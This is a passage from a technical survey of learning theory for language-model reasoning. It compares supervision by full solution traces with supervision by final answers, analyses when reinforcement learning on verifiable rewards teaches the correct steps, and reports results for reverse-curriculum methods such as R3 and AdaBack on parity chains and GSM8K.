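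The bound also compares the two learners at different accuracies, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon/24$. No general bound exists when both learners have the same accuracy, because for any factor there is a class where the gap exceeds $T/\varepsilon$ by that factor. Those classes are constructed for the chosen $\varepsilon$, so they are weak evidence about natural tasks.

Randomness makes full traces less informative too, because a trace contains only one sample from each step's probabilities. Small errors in estimating those probabilities can also build up. Suppose a process writes a 1 with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, and the answer is whether a 1 ever appears. The probability that a 1 appears is 0.63, but a learner that estimates the step probability as 0.012 would put it at 0.70. The general guarantee for full traces therefore requires a one-step error $T$ times smaller than the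 error allowed in the answer.

### Parity and the cost of computation

The enumeration takes an enormous amount of computation, but that alone doesn't rule out a better method. Parity is the standard example of a task that seems to be inherently hard. The input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers in a secret subset of positions. For the list −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and the secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the running products are −1, 1 and −1, so the answer is −1.

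Answers alone contain enough information to find the subset. Any two different subsets give different answers on exactly half of all possible lists, so each random example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. With 100 positions, a little over 100 examples will almost certainly leave only the right one. But the same fact makes the search hard. If the secret subset has 50 positions and a guess gets 49 of them right, its answers are still correct only half the time, the same as for any other wrong guess. There are about $10^{29}$ subsets of that size.

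Running products let the learner do fifty short searches instead of one impossible search. The first product always equals the number in one particular position, which the learner can find by checking 100 candidates. The second equals the first times one more number, so the learner checks the remaining positions, and so on.

Wies and colleagues (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate labels can greatly reduce the number of gradient updates needed to learn parities over half of the $d$ input bits. Each label depends on only a few earlier bits. With these labels, a simple sequence-to-sequence model reaches any chosen error rate after a number of updates polynomial in $d$. Without them, the error stays close to one half for most target subsets unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$.

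The negative half of this theorem is about gradient training. A program that solves systems of linear equations can recover the secret subset quickly from answers alone, provided the answers contain no errors. This method fails when the answers contain random errors, and theorists generally assume that no efficient algorithm can learn parity with noise. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* uses this assumption to prove hardness for every kind of learner. Its example is a class of logistic rules, which compute the probability that the next bit is 1 from a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits. These rules can encode noisy parity, so under the assumption no polynomial-time method can learn the class from answers. With full traces, the best weights are easy to find, because the trace contains the inputs and result of each step, which makes each step an ordinary logistic regression.

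The same class also shows how far apart the two costs can be. For traces of $d^2$ steps, the learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ full traces or $d^2/\varepsilon$ answers, up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 100$, that is 100 times as many examples for traces of 10,000 steps. A larger dataset could make up for that difference, but under the noisy-parity assumption it couldn't make the computation feasible. (Later sections return to parity under reinforcement learning, where the learner writes its own steps, and to an experiment that reveals the start of a chain of parities.)

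### What one trace is worth

Worst-case bounds don't distinguish between an informative trace and a useless one. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how well the traces of a particular task separate the true rule from its competitors. For two rules $h_1$ and $h_2$, the measure is

$$I(h_1, h_2) = -\log \Pr\big[h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ give the same trace and the same answer}\big]$$

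The CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$, written $I(\varepsilon)$, is the smallest value of this measure between the true rule and any rule that gives wrong answers more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. It is the value for whichever of these rules is hardest to detect.

The sample bound follows in a few lines. A bad rule matches one full-trace example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, so it matches $m$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. If the class contains $|H|$ rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most $|H|e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

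$$m = \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

For answers alone, the same argument puts $\varepsilon$ in the denominator. Suppose the class has a million rules, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the hardest bad rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of questions but a different trace on half of all questions. Then $I(\varepsilon)$ is 0.69, and 25 full traces are enough. With answers alone, the bound is about 1,700 examples.

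The measure gives the expected results at the extremes. If the trace is unrelated to the answer, an example with a full trace teaches the learner no more than an example with only the answer. If the trace contains the whole rule, one example is enough. The measure is never below $\varepsilon$, so traces can't hurt in this setting. It also gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed. With fewer than $\log(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ examples, the probability that some bad rule fits everything the learner has seen is at least $\delta$.

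Altabaa and colleagues computed the measure for two artificial tasks. The first uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The answer is whether the machine ends in its accepting state, and the trace lists the states it visited. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that a learner would need about 600 times fewer examples if they included traces. In simulations, the actual saving was between 100 and 1,000 times. The second task uses rules like the three-token one above, but with eight weights and 16 steps. The predicted saving was about sixfold, roughly a hundredth of that predicted for the automata, and the measured saving was about fivefold.

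They also tried partial traces for the automata, revealing only the first few of the ten states. Each extra state helped, but the gains tapered off, and most of the information came from the early states. This is encouraging for training that supervises the start of a solution. However, an automaton uses the same table of moves throughout, so the early moves already test the rule for the later ones. The results might be quite different for a mathematics problem whose one hard idea comes near the end.

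The same proof covers datasets that mix full traces with bare answers. If each full trace comes with $\gamma$ answer-only examples, the number of full traces needed is

$$m = \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma\varepsilon + I(\varepsilon)}$$

Each trace contributes $I(\varepsilon)$ to the evidence and each bare answer contributes $\varepsilon$, so a trace is worth $I(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ answers. In the million-rule example, this ratio is 69, and a learner with only 10 full traces would need about 990 answers to supply the rest of the evidence. In the company-reports dataset of Pang and colleagues, each worked example came with ten bare answers. By this formula, the bare answers would contribute more in total than the worked examples only if a trace were worth fewer than ten answers.

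The trade is linear, so a buyer should spend the whole budget on whichever kind of example gives more evidence per dollar. That conclusion is probably too simple for real models, because the formula assumes that the learner can search the whole class for a rule that fits. Parity shows how much harder that search can be with only answers. A few traces might be worth far more than their share of the evidence if they make the search feasible.

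### Choosing which steps to ask about

So far, the supervision in the data has been fixed in advance. A learner that can choose which steps to see may do better by requesting only some of them. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for semiautomata, in which a fixed rule determines each new state from the current state and the next input. An example is keeping a running total modulo 7. The trace is the list of states, and the answer is the last one.

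The learner has access to an oracle. In each query, it submits any starting state and any sequence of inputs, and the oracle returns the final state. A single intermediate state therefore takes one query, and a full trace takes $T$. A learner that always requests full traces needs at least about $dT$ queries in the worst case, even to reach 75% accuracy, where $d$ is the Natarajan dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to rules with more than two outputs. A learner that requests only final answers also needs at least about $dT$ queries. It uses one query per example but needs $T$ times as many examples.

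Their algorithm, AutoLearn, gets below this by cutting long problems into blocks. It obtains the states at the block boundaries, trains a model to get from one boundary to the next, and chains that model to solve the whole problem. But errors accumulate across blocks. If a problem has 100 blocks and the final answer may be wrong a quarter of the time, each block can have an error rate of only 1 in 400. If the blocks are single steps, ordinary training needs about $dT$ examples to reach the required accuracy, which removes the advantage.

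AutoLearn uses boosting to reach high accuracy with fewer queries. It trains several mediocre models in turn, each with more emphasis on the blocks that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. The simplest version, with blocks of length $\tau$, needs about $d(\tau + T/\tau)$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Long blocks take more queries to label, but short ones require a lower error rate, so the best compromise is $\tau = \sqrt{T}$. For a trace of 10,000 steps, that means blocks of 100 steps and about $200d$ queries, compared with $10{,}000d$ for full traces.

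The full algorithm cuts the blocks into smaller blocks, and repeats this down to single steps. A trace of 65,536 steps becomes 16 blocks of 4,096, each of which becomes 16 blocks of 256, and so on. The number of queries then grows as

$$2^{\tilde{O}(\sqrt{\log T})} \cdot \frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

with further logarithmic factors in the number of states, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. This grows more slowly than any fixed power of $T$, so as traces get longer, the share of steps that need a label shrinks towards zero. But the tilde hides constants and slowly growing terms in the exponent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving at any particular length, such as 65,536.

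A learner can also request complete traces only for problems that are hard for its current models. Rajaraman and colleagues report that this lowers the number of queries from about $dT/\varepsilon$ to $d/\varepsilon + dT$. For $T = 1{,}000$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is $1{,}100d$ queries instead of $100{,}000d$.

One objection is that finding a single intermediate state may take as much work as producing the whole trace up to it. To get the running total after 500 numbers, for example, a person normally has to add all 500. Rajaraman and colleagues reply that for tasks such as modular arithmetic, many processors can work on separate stretches at once and combine the results, which takes time proportional to $\log t$ for step $t$ instead of $t$. This shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily reduce the total work, so the result is more relevant to labels from a parallel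 program than to labels from a human annotator.

Another limitation is that a block can stand alone only if its starting state contains all the earlier information it needs. A running total meets this condition, but a step in a mathematical argument may depend on a definition or special case from many lines earlier. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can read their whole history, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Rajaraman and colleagues relax the restriction by letting a state represent a whole block of tokens, such as everything in a fixed attention window.

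### Where real models break the assumptions

The deterministic theory assumes that one rule generated every trace, so each question has exactly one correct trace. The pen problem violates this assumption because the discount can be taken off the total or off the price of each pen. If two annotators choose differently, no deterministic rule fits both solutions, and a learner that searches for a perfectly fitting rule won't find one. The bagging guarantee also counts a trace as wrong if it differs from the target by a single token, even if its reasoning is sound.

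The stochastic version allows several traces for the same question but still assumes that they all come from one fixed set of probabilities. A question can also have more than one correct answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* notes that a single correct output is natural for yes/no questions, but that a theorem can have several valid proofs and a more realistic theory would accept any of them.

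All of these guarantees for full traces also assume that the true rule is in the learner's class. Altabaa and colleagues describe how learning can fail without this assumption. Suppose some rule in the class gets every answer right, but no rule can reproduce any of the reference traces. Every rule then makes a trace error on every question, so a learner that minimizes trace errors has no basis for choosing the rule that gets the answers right. If it trained only on the answers, it would have the usual guarantee. A small model that imitates solutions from a much stronger one could face a milder form of this problem, since it may be able to reach the answers by a simpler route than the one it is copying. Altabaa and colleagues leave open how such a learner should balance errors in the trace against errors in the answer.

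## When reward on the final answer teaches the right steps

The answer-only learners in the previous section search for a rule that fits fixed data. In RLVR, the model writes its own steps, and training strengthens the steps that tend to come before an accepted answer. This can teach the right steps only if each one makes an accepted answer more likely and the model already takes it often enough for the difference to show up in the rewards.

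### The task-advantage ratio

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) treat a trace as a sequence of $T$ choices. At each step the model picks an operation from a fixed set, and that operation produces the next token. The model can already carry out every operation, so training only changes how often it picks each one at each step. An automatic check accepts or rejects the finished trace. One sequence of operations is defined as the right one and always passes, but others may pass too.

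The task-advantage ratio compares the chance of success with and without a given operation at a given step:

$$\rho = \frac{\Pr[\text{accepted} \mid \text{the model picks this operation}]}{\Pr[\text{accepted} \mid \text{the model picks a different one}]}$$

Both probabilities average over the model's other choices, so $\rho$ depends on the model as well as on the problem.

Training in this set-up imitates accepted rollouts and discards the rest. Suppose the model picks an operation with probability $q$, and the operation appears in a share $q'$ of the accepted rollouts. The expected change in the operation's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, is proportional to

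$$q' - q = q'(1-q)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

By Bayes' rule, $q'/q$ is the success rate with the operation divided by the model's overall success rate. The overall rate is an average of the rates with and without the operation, so $q'$ exceeds $q$ exactly when $\rho$ is above 1. In that case training reinforces the operation, and if $\rho$ is below 1, training suppresses it.

The three pen traces from the latent-variable calculation give these ratios for the discount step:

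| Discount on 72 dollars | Chance of 54 with this step | Chance of 54 without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| Left out | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

The false step's ratio starts above 1 because the model's main alternative is to leave out the discount. After one round of exact reweighting, most of the other traces are sound and the false step's ratio falls to 0.59, so its early gain reverses.

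### How long training takes

Because the ratio changes during training, its starting value can't guarantee success. Barzilai and colleagues therefore assume that at every step the right operation has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$ and every other operation has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the base model and for every model that picks each right operation at least as often. RLVR then reaches an accuracy of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, with high probability, after a number of updates equal to

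$$\frac{C\,(1 + 1/\alpha)\;T^2 \log(T/m)}{m^2}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $p_0$ is the base model's lowest probability of picking the right operation at any step, and $m$ is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $p_0$. The proof shows that the model learns the right sequence of operations as well as the right answer.

The number of updates grows with the square of the trace length, up to a logarithmic factor. The factor $1 + 1/\alpha$ is 2 when the margin $\alpha$ is 1 and 101 when it is 0.01. A weaker base model also raises the bound, by a factor of more than 100 when $p_0$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

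The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The pen example violates it at the start, where the false step has a ratio of 1.8, but training still comes to favor the sound trace if each trace's success rate stays fixed. The theorem and the examples that follow come from a single preprint, whose experiments simulate this simplified model instead of training a language model.

### Three problems with different margins

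In Barzilai and colleagues' version of parity, the model looks for the secret subset by scanning a list of $d$ numbers from left to right. At each position it either multiplies the number into a running product or ignores it. The base model chooses at random.

Suppose it makes the right choice at one position. The other $d-1$ choices are all right with probability $1/2^{d-1}$, and the answer is then certain to be correct. Otherwise the model has computed the parity of a different subset, which agrees with the right answer half the time. The chance of success is therefore

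$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\right)$$

After a wrong choice it is exactly one half, so the margin is $\alpha = 1/2^{d-1}$. For 20 positions that is about 0.000002, and the factor $1 + 1/\alpha$ is over 500,000. Reward on the answer does favour the right choices, but far too weakly to be useful. (Learners that see the running products avoid this problem, as the previous section explained.)

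A better base model would make the margin much larger. If the model already makes each choice correctly with probability $q$, the same calculation gives a margin of $q^{d-1}$. At $q = 0.9$ and 20 positions, the margin is 0.135, and the factor falls to about 8.

Parity is unusual because one mistake reduces the chance of a correct answer as much as ten do. Barzilai and colleagues consider a more forgiving problem, in which each wrong step $s$ multiplies the chance of success by some $\lambda_s$ below 1 and doesn't change the probability of choosing correctly later. The other steps then cancel from the ratio, so $\rho = 1/\lambda_s$ for the right operation. If every mistake multiplies the chance of success by 0.8, the margin is 0.25 regardless of the trace's length.

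They argue that language models are closer to this case than to parity, since a model can often reach the right answer despite some faulty steps. That is plausible, but they leave measuring the ratio in real models as an open problem. The formula also implies that the reward discourages a mistake less when it is easier to recover from. At $\lambda_s = 0.99$ the margin is only about 0.01, and a mistake that never affects the answer has a ratio of exactly 1.

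The last problem has only two steps. The question is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and at each step the model writes either 1 or 2. The check accepts 1, 1 for either question but accepts 2, 2 only when the question is 1, so writing 2 twice is right half the time.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, it succeeds when it also writes 1 at the other, which has probability $p$. If it writes 2, it must write 2 again and the question must be 1, so the probability is $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for writing 1 is

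$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

This equals 1 at $p = 1/3$. A base model that starts with $p$ above $1/3$ reaches 100% accuracy. One that starts below $1/3$ learns to write 2 every time and ends at 50% accuracy, for any learning rate, in the limit of large batches and long training.

The problem wouldn't be visible in the reward curve. Accuracy is $p^2 + (1-p)^2/2$, which is lowest at $p = 1/3$, so training raises accuracy by moving $p$ away from 1/3 in either direction. A model that starts at $p = 0.25$ goes from 34% to 50% as it unlearns the right steps, while one that starts at $p = 0.4$ goes from 34% to 100%.

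The trap depends on the model choosing without regard to the question. A model that could choose separately for each question would learn to write 1, 1 for question 2, since the check accepts nothing else. For question 1, it would settle on whichever accepted pair had the highest initial probability. Its accuracy would reach 100%, but if it started with $p$ below one half, it would use the wrong steps on half of the questions.

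### How often the base model succeeds

The convergence bound is on the number of updates, and each update needs a batch of accepted rollouts. In the proof, the number of updates and the batch size both grow with the square of the trace length $T$, so the total number of accepted rollouts grows as $T^4$, up to logarithmic factors. This total excludes the rejected rollouts that the procedure generates before each success.

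Rejected rollouts can use most of the compute. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, the model makes each choice correctly half the time, and each mistake multiplies the chance of success by 0.8. The margin is a comfortable 0.25, but the model's average chance of success is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. If any mistake makes success impossible, the ratio is infinite, its best possible value, but the model would succeed only about once in a million attempts even with 20 steps.

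*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that any method that can only sample from the base model and check finished outputs will, in some cases, need many checks to find a rewarded output. The number depends on a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the target model writes a text than the base model does. In the paper's example, the base model writes random bits. If the coefficient can be as large as $C$, then for some choice of rewarded outputs, a method that checks at most $C/40$ outputs has at most a 1 in 4 chance of finding one. For a coefficient of a million, that is 25,000 checks. The result doesn't cover methods that can also score unfinished outputs.

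### When answers are nearly as informative as step scores

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, surprisingly, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-level rewards, up to factors polynomial in the trace length. Their learner starts with a fixed collection of traces. With step-level supervision it sees a reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total reward for each trace, which is assumed to be the sum of the step rewards.

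The method works like finding the price of each item in a shop from a pile of receipts that show only totals. The learner considers a class of possible reward functions, which must include the true one, and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them. For $n$ traces, the error in estimating a model's expected total reward is at most about

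$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For traces ten times as long, the learner needs about 1,000 times as many of them to reach the same error, if $C$ stays the same.

$C$ expresses the coverage assumption. It is the largest ratio, at any step, between how often the model being evaluated takes a given action in a given state and how often that state and action appear together in the data. If the model takes an action in 20% of its traces and the data contain it in 5%, the ratio for that action is 4. The simplest version of the theorem requires good coverage of every model that training might produce.

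Coverage of single steps can be far better than coverage of whole traces. Suppose each trace in the data has 20 steps, each a random choice between two actions, and the state is just the position in the trace. Each action that the target model takes appears in half the traces, so $C$ is 2, but the target's complete sequence appears in only about one in a million. The main technical result of Jia and colleagues is that single-step coverage, as measured by $C$, is enough even when the learner observes rewards only for whole traces.

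They conclude that if step-level supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithm, not a lack of information in the outcomes. The two-step problem of Barzilai and colleagues is consistent with this conclusion. A learner that tried all four sequences on a few questions would quickly find the right one, so the answers contain enough information. RLVR can still fail on this problem because it reinforces whatever currently succeeds most often.

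### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter for reasoning

A sum of step rewards describes many reasoning tasks poorly. Consider a lock with 20 switches, each of which must be up or down. If the lock shows whether each switch is right, one attempt reveals the whole combination. If it shows only the number of correct switches, each attempt gives one equation in 20 unknowns, and about 20 random attempts are enough to work out the combination. If it shows only whether it has opened, random guessing takes about a million attempts on average.

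Random attempts set each switch correctly half the time in all of these versions, so coverage is equally good. The versions differ in how they combine the switches. The number of correct switches is a sum, but the lock's reward is a product because the lock opens only if every switch is right.

Ren and Xie prove the general result in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), also a preprint. When the final reward is a sum over steps, and each step can earn up to one point, their algorithm needs about $T^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ traces. They show that no algorithm can improve on the $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ growth. According to them, losing the step rewards multiplies the number of traces needed by $T$. When the final reward is a product over steps, any learner may need about $2^T$ traces, even if coverage is good and the effects of actions aren't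 random.

The lock can't satisfy both the sum assumption and the coverage assumption. Any reward can be written as a sum by giving all of it to the last step, and this works for the lock if the state at that step records how the learner set every earlier switch. But the data then contain the right final state only about once in a million attempts, so $C$ is about a million.

The same difficulty arises with language models. If the state is the whole text so far, it includes every earlier choice, and good coverage of single steps is as hard to get as good coverage of whole traces. Coverage can be much better if different texts count as the same state. For example, two derivations that both arrive at 72 dollars might be interchangeable for all later steps. The theorem is useful for reasoning only to the extent that the learner can recognise such equivalences.

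Emadi makes a similar point about his own model of sequential reasoning, where every step must be valid. He says the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't cover his model because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length. He also shows that a sum can represent validity poorly. A 100-step trace whose steps are each right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps but is entirely correct only 37% of the time. In a small test on 50 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, 16% scored at least 0.8 on the additive measure and still gave the wrong answer.

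### Learners that collect their own traces

RLVR doesn't work from a fixed dataset, so a theory of learners that explore is closer to it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give such learners an algorithm that needs about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, T^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

traces, where $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage ratio under the best possible distribution of data. The outcome is again a sum of step rewards, and the candidate functions must be rich enough to represent the true ones and the calculations made with them.

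The same paper also proves a lower bound, using a two-step problem where the effect of every action is known and the reward is a simple function of $d$ parameters. Existing algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts when they see a reward after each step, but any learner that sees only the total reward needs a number exponential in $d$. This is consistent with the paper's earlier result only if $C_{\text{cov}}$ is also exponential in $d$ for this problem. Step rewards let the learner exploit the simple form of the reward function without good coverage, which it can't do from totals alone.

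The problem has only two steps, so long traces can't be the cause. The example is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that mathematics problems resemble it. They do show that fitting step rewards first and then learning from them is unreliable when the learner has to explore. The learner can keep following a badly fitted reward to places where it gathers no information that would correct the fit. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future success together.

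Unlike GRPO, these algorithms search large classes of functions for the best fit, and the theorems bound the number of traces needed, not the computing time. A favourable bound therefore shows that outcomes contain enough information for some learner, but a language model trained by policy gradient may still fail to use it.

### How the signal fades and where to put checks

In Emadi's model, a step gets exponentially harder to learn from reward on the final answer as its distance from the answer grows. A trace moves between abstract states that represent the content of the reasoning, and its probability of being in each state differs after a good step and a bad one. Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of this difference. For example, if a trace is either on track or off track and has a 5% chance of switching at each step, $\eta$ is 0.81.

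Let $\Delta^2$ measure the difference immediately after step $t$. A test that uses only the final outcomes, with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$, then needs at least

$$n \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,T-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

of them when the surviving difference $\eta^{T-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, the test can reach back about 110 steps from the answer. With $\eta = 0.7$, it can reach back only about 32. More data help very little. At $\eta = 0.9$, doubling the number of outcomes extends the reach by fewer than seven steps.

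This bound limits what a model can learn about individual steps more than it limits the model's accuracy. If the outcomes after a good and a bad step are almost impossible to tell apart, the bad step hardly changes the chance of a right answer, and its task-advantage ratio is close to 1. A model can therefore score well while its early steps remain unreliable, although many such steps together may still lower accuracy substantially. When any single mistake makes the final answer wrong, the signal weakens because right answers become rare, as with the lock.

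The bound also applies only to tests that ignore the states between the step and the outcome. In the on-track example, a learner that could recognise the state at every step could estimate the 5% switching rate from neighbouring steps and use it to calculate the effect of an early mistake. Recognising those states in real text may be as hard as labelling the steps, and Emadi leaves learning them to future work. GRPO judges early steps directly by final outcomes, so it is closer to the case the bound describes.

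An intermediate check shortens the distance between a step and the signal used to judge it. If a check comes at step $u$, the exponent for an earlier step $t$ is $u - t$ instead of $T - t$. The hardest step to judge is the one furthest from its next check, so the best schedule makes the longest gap as short as possible. When every step weakens the signal equally, the checks should be evenly spaced, and with $m$ checks the longest gap is $T/(m+1)$, rounded up. Labeling every $k$-th step keeps the longest gap at about $k$, and the number of traces needed to judge the hardest step grows as $(1/\eta)^k$.

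For a trace of 1,000 steps and the same million outcomes, 9 evenly spaced checks make every step learnable at $\eta = 0.9$, and 31 do so at $\eta = 0.7$. To keep the number of traces polynomial in the trace length $T$, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to $T/\log T$, so the gap between checks can grow only logarithmically. AutoLearn, the block-based algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues, works with sparser labels, but in its setting a fixed rule determines every state and the learner can start from any state.

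If some parts of a trace blur the signal more than others, Emadi's method places each check as late as possible while keeping the total loss since the last check within a limit, so checks are closer together where the signal fades fastest. In a simulation with 20 equally noisy steps and three checks, even spacing had a worst-case error 40 to 47% lower than random schedules or ones that bunched the checks at either end. These results come from one preprint, and the spacing test used artificial chains, so the exact numbers are a weak guide to real traces.

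What a check measures matters as much as its position. The spacing results require a check on the state the trace has reached, whereas under Emadi's definition, partial supervision labels whether individual steps are valid. Suppose the pen trace begins with "3 boxes of 12 make 38 pens" and continues "38 pens at 2 dollars cost 76 dollars". The second line follows from the first, so a label for that step alone would be "valid". Comparing the total of 76 with the known value of 72 would expose the earlier mistake.

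## Revealing the start of a worked solution

RLVR can't improve a model on problems it never solves, because every rollout in the group then gets the same reward. Worked solutions to those problems can help even if the model doesn't imitate them. In hint methods such as PrefixRL, the model continues from the opening of a solution, gets a reward based on its answer, and learns only from the text it wrote itself.

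### Learning a solution from its end

Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A full attempt then succeeds with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 16$, that is 1 in 65,536.

If the training program reveals the first 15 steps, the model has to write only the last one, and half of its attempts succeed. Once the model has learned that step, the program reveals only 14. The model can already finish from step 15, so its chance of success is again about one half. Working backwards this way takes 16 short searches, and about half the attempts in each one succeed.

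Starting the model later in the solution also makes the reward more specific. If the model sees the first three lines of the pen solution, only the subtraction is left, so checking the answer effectively checks that step. If it sees only two lines, it can again miscalculate 25% of 72 as 20 and still reach the correct answer, 54.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought this idea from robotics and game playing to language models in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They cut each solution at five or six points and trained the model to complete the solution from the cut nearest the answer, then from earlier ones. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever training moved to an earlier cut, perhaps because the model had overfitted to the short completions. Their final method, R3, therefore mixes all the starting points throughout training.

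With Llama 2 7B, SFT alone scored 41.6% on GSM8K. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 44.7%, the staged version reached 47.7%, and R3 reached 50.5%. Across eight reasoning tasks, R3 averaged 65.6%, against 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Training without the starting points far from the answer hurt accuracy, while training without the easiest ones made little difference.

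### How AdaBack decides what to reveal

R3 uses the same number of cuts for every problem, however hard it is. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, instead adjust the revealed share separately for each problem. Their method, adaptive backtracking or AdaBack, stores an interval $[\rho_{\min}, \rho_{\max}]$ for each problem, which starts as $[0, 1]$. Each time the problem comes up, training does the following:

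1. Draw a share $\rho$ uniformly from the interval.
2. Reveal that share of the reference solution's tokens, counted from the start, and sample eight completions.
3. Compare their average reward $r$ with a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.5.
4. Update the interval:

$$r < \tau:\quad \rho_{\min} \leftarrow \rho \qquad\qquad r \geq \tau:\quad \rho_{\max} \leftarrow \rho,\;\; \rho_{\min} \leftarrow 0$$

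If a solution has 100 tokens and the first draw is 0.6, the model sees the first 60 tokens. Six of its eight completions are correct, so the interval becomes $[0, 0.6]$. The next draw is 0.2, and only one completion is correct, so the interval becomes $[0.2, 0.6]$. The third draw is 0.45, and four completions are correct, which just meets the threshold, so the interval becomes $[0, 0.45]$.

This is a binary search for a target that moves as the model improves. Resetting the lower end to zero after a success allows the next draw to reveal very little of the solution. The upper end never rises, so the model never gets more help on a problem than it had at its last success on that problem.

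A problem with no history gets its first interval from running averages over the other problems. In 10% of draws, the model sees none of the solution, because otherwise it would rarely practise solving hard problems from scratch, as it must at test time. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

### The chain of parities

Amani and colleagues built an artificial task to find out whether AdaBack can succeed where SFT and reinforcement learning both fail. The input is a string of bits $x_1, \dots, x_L$. For each of them, the model writes a free bit $y_i$, which can be either 0 or 1, and then a check bit

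$$z_i = z_{i-1} \oplus y_i \oplus x_i$$

with $z_0 = 0$. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the result is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. For the input 1, 0, 1 and the free bits 0, 1, 1, the check bits are 1, 0, 0. Every check bit must be right, so with 16 input bits a model that guesses succeeds once in 65,536 attempts.

The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and 1,024 solved examples of 16 bits each. The model first learned the output format through SFT. It then received a reward of 1 for a fully correct output and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward stayed at 0.1, while AdaBack solved the task in under 700 iterations. R3, with a cut at every space, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

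SFT failed even though the data contained every step. The last check bit depends on three of the 47 bits before it. As with the earlier parities, the examples contain enough information to identify those three bits, but gradient descent needs many more examples to find them.

AdaBack's rollouts let the model compare different completions of the same opening, whereas the dataset has just one completion for each opening. When only the last pair of bits is missing, the model tries both values of the free bit. The correct check bit flips when the free bit does, which shows that the free bit is one of the three bits that determine the check bit and leaves two to find. Amani and colleagues offer this explanation informally and leave the exact training dynamics open.

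The task suits the method unusually well. Unlike in mathematics benchmarks, a single wrong step ruins the output and the reward covers every check bit, so a solution with a wrong step is never rewarded.

### Results on mathematics problems

Amani and colleagues also trained Llama 3 base models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and DeepScaleR, in increasing order of difficulty. They added two variants of GSM8K, one with all numbers written in base 7 and one with pairs of problems joined to make the solutions longer. The table gives test accuracy in percent, first for the 1B model and then for the 3B model.

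| Training | GSM8K | MATH | DeepScaleR | Base 7 | Joined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the base model | 7.9 / 63.7 | 6.4 / 15.0 | 6.8 / 6.6 | 4.8 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 36.7 / 72.7 | 7.4 / 17.7 | 7.1 / 9.1 | 14.4 / 45.4 | 6.9 / 42.7 |
| R3 on the base model | 41.5 / 74.2 | 7.8 / 19.2 | 6.6 / 9.6 | – | – |
| AdaBack on the base model | 39.2 / 73.3 | 9.1 / 19.1 | 9.0 / 10.6 | 18.4 / 43.9 | 8.5 / 49.2 |
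| SFT, then AdaBack | 43.2 / 70.7 | 9.5 / 19.9 | 9.5 / 12.5 | 24.5 / 49.9 | 11.3 / 42.2 |

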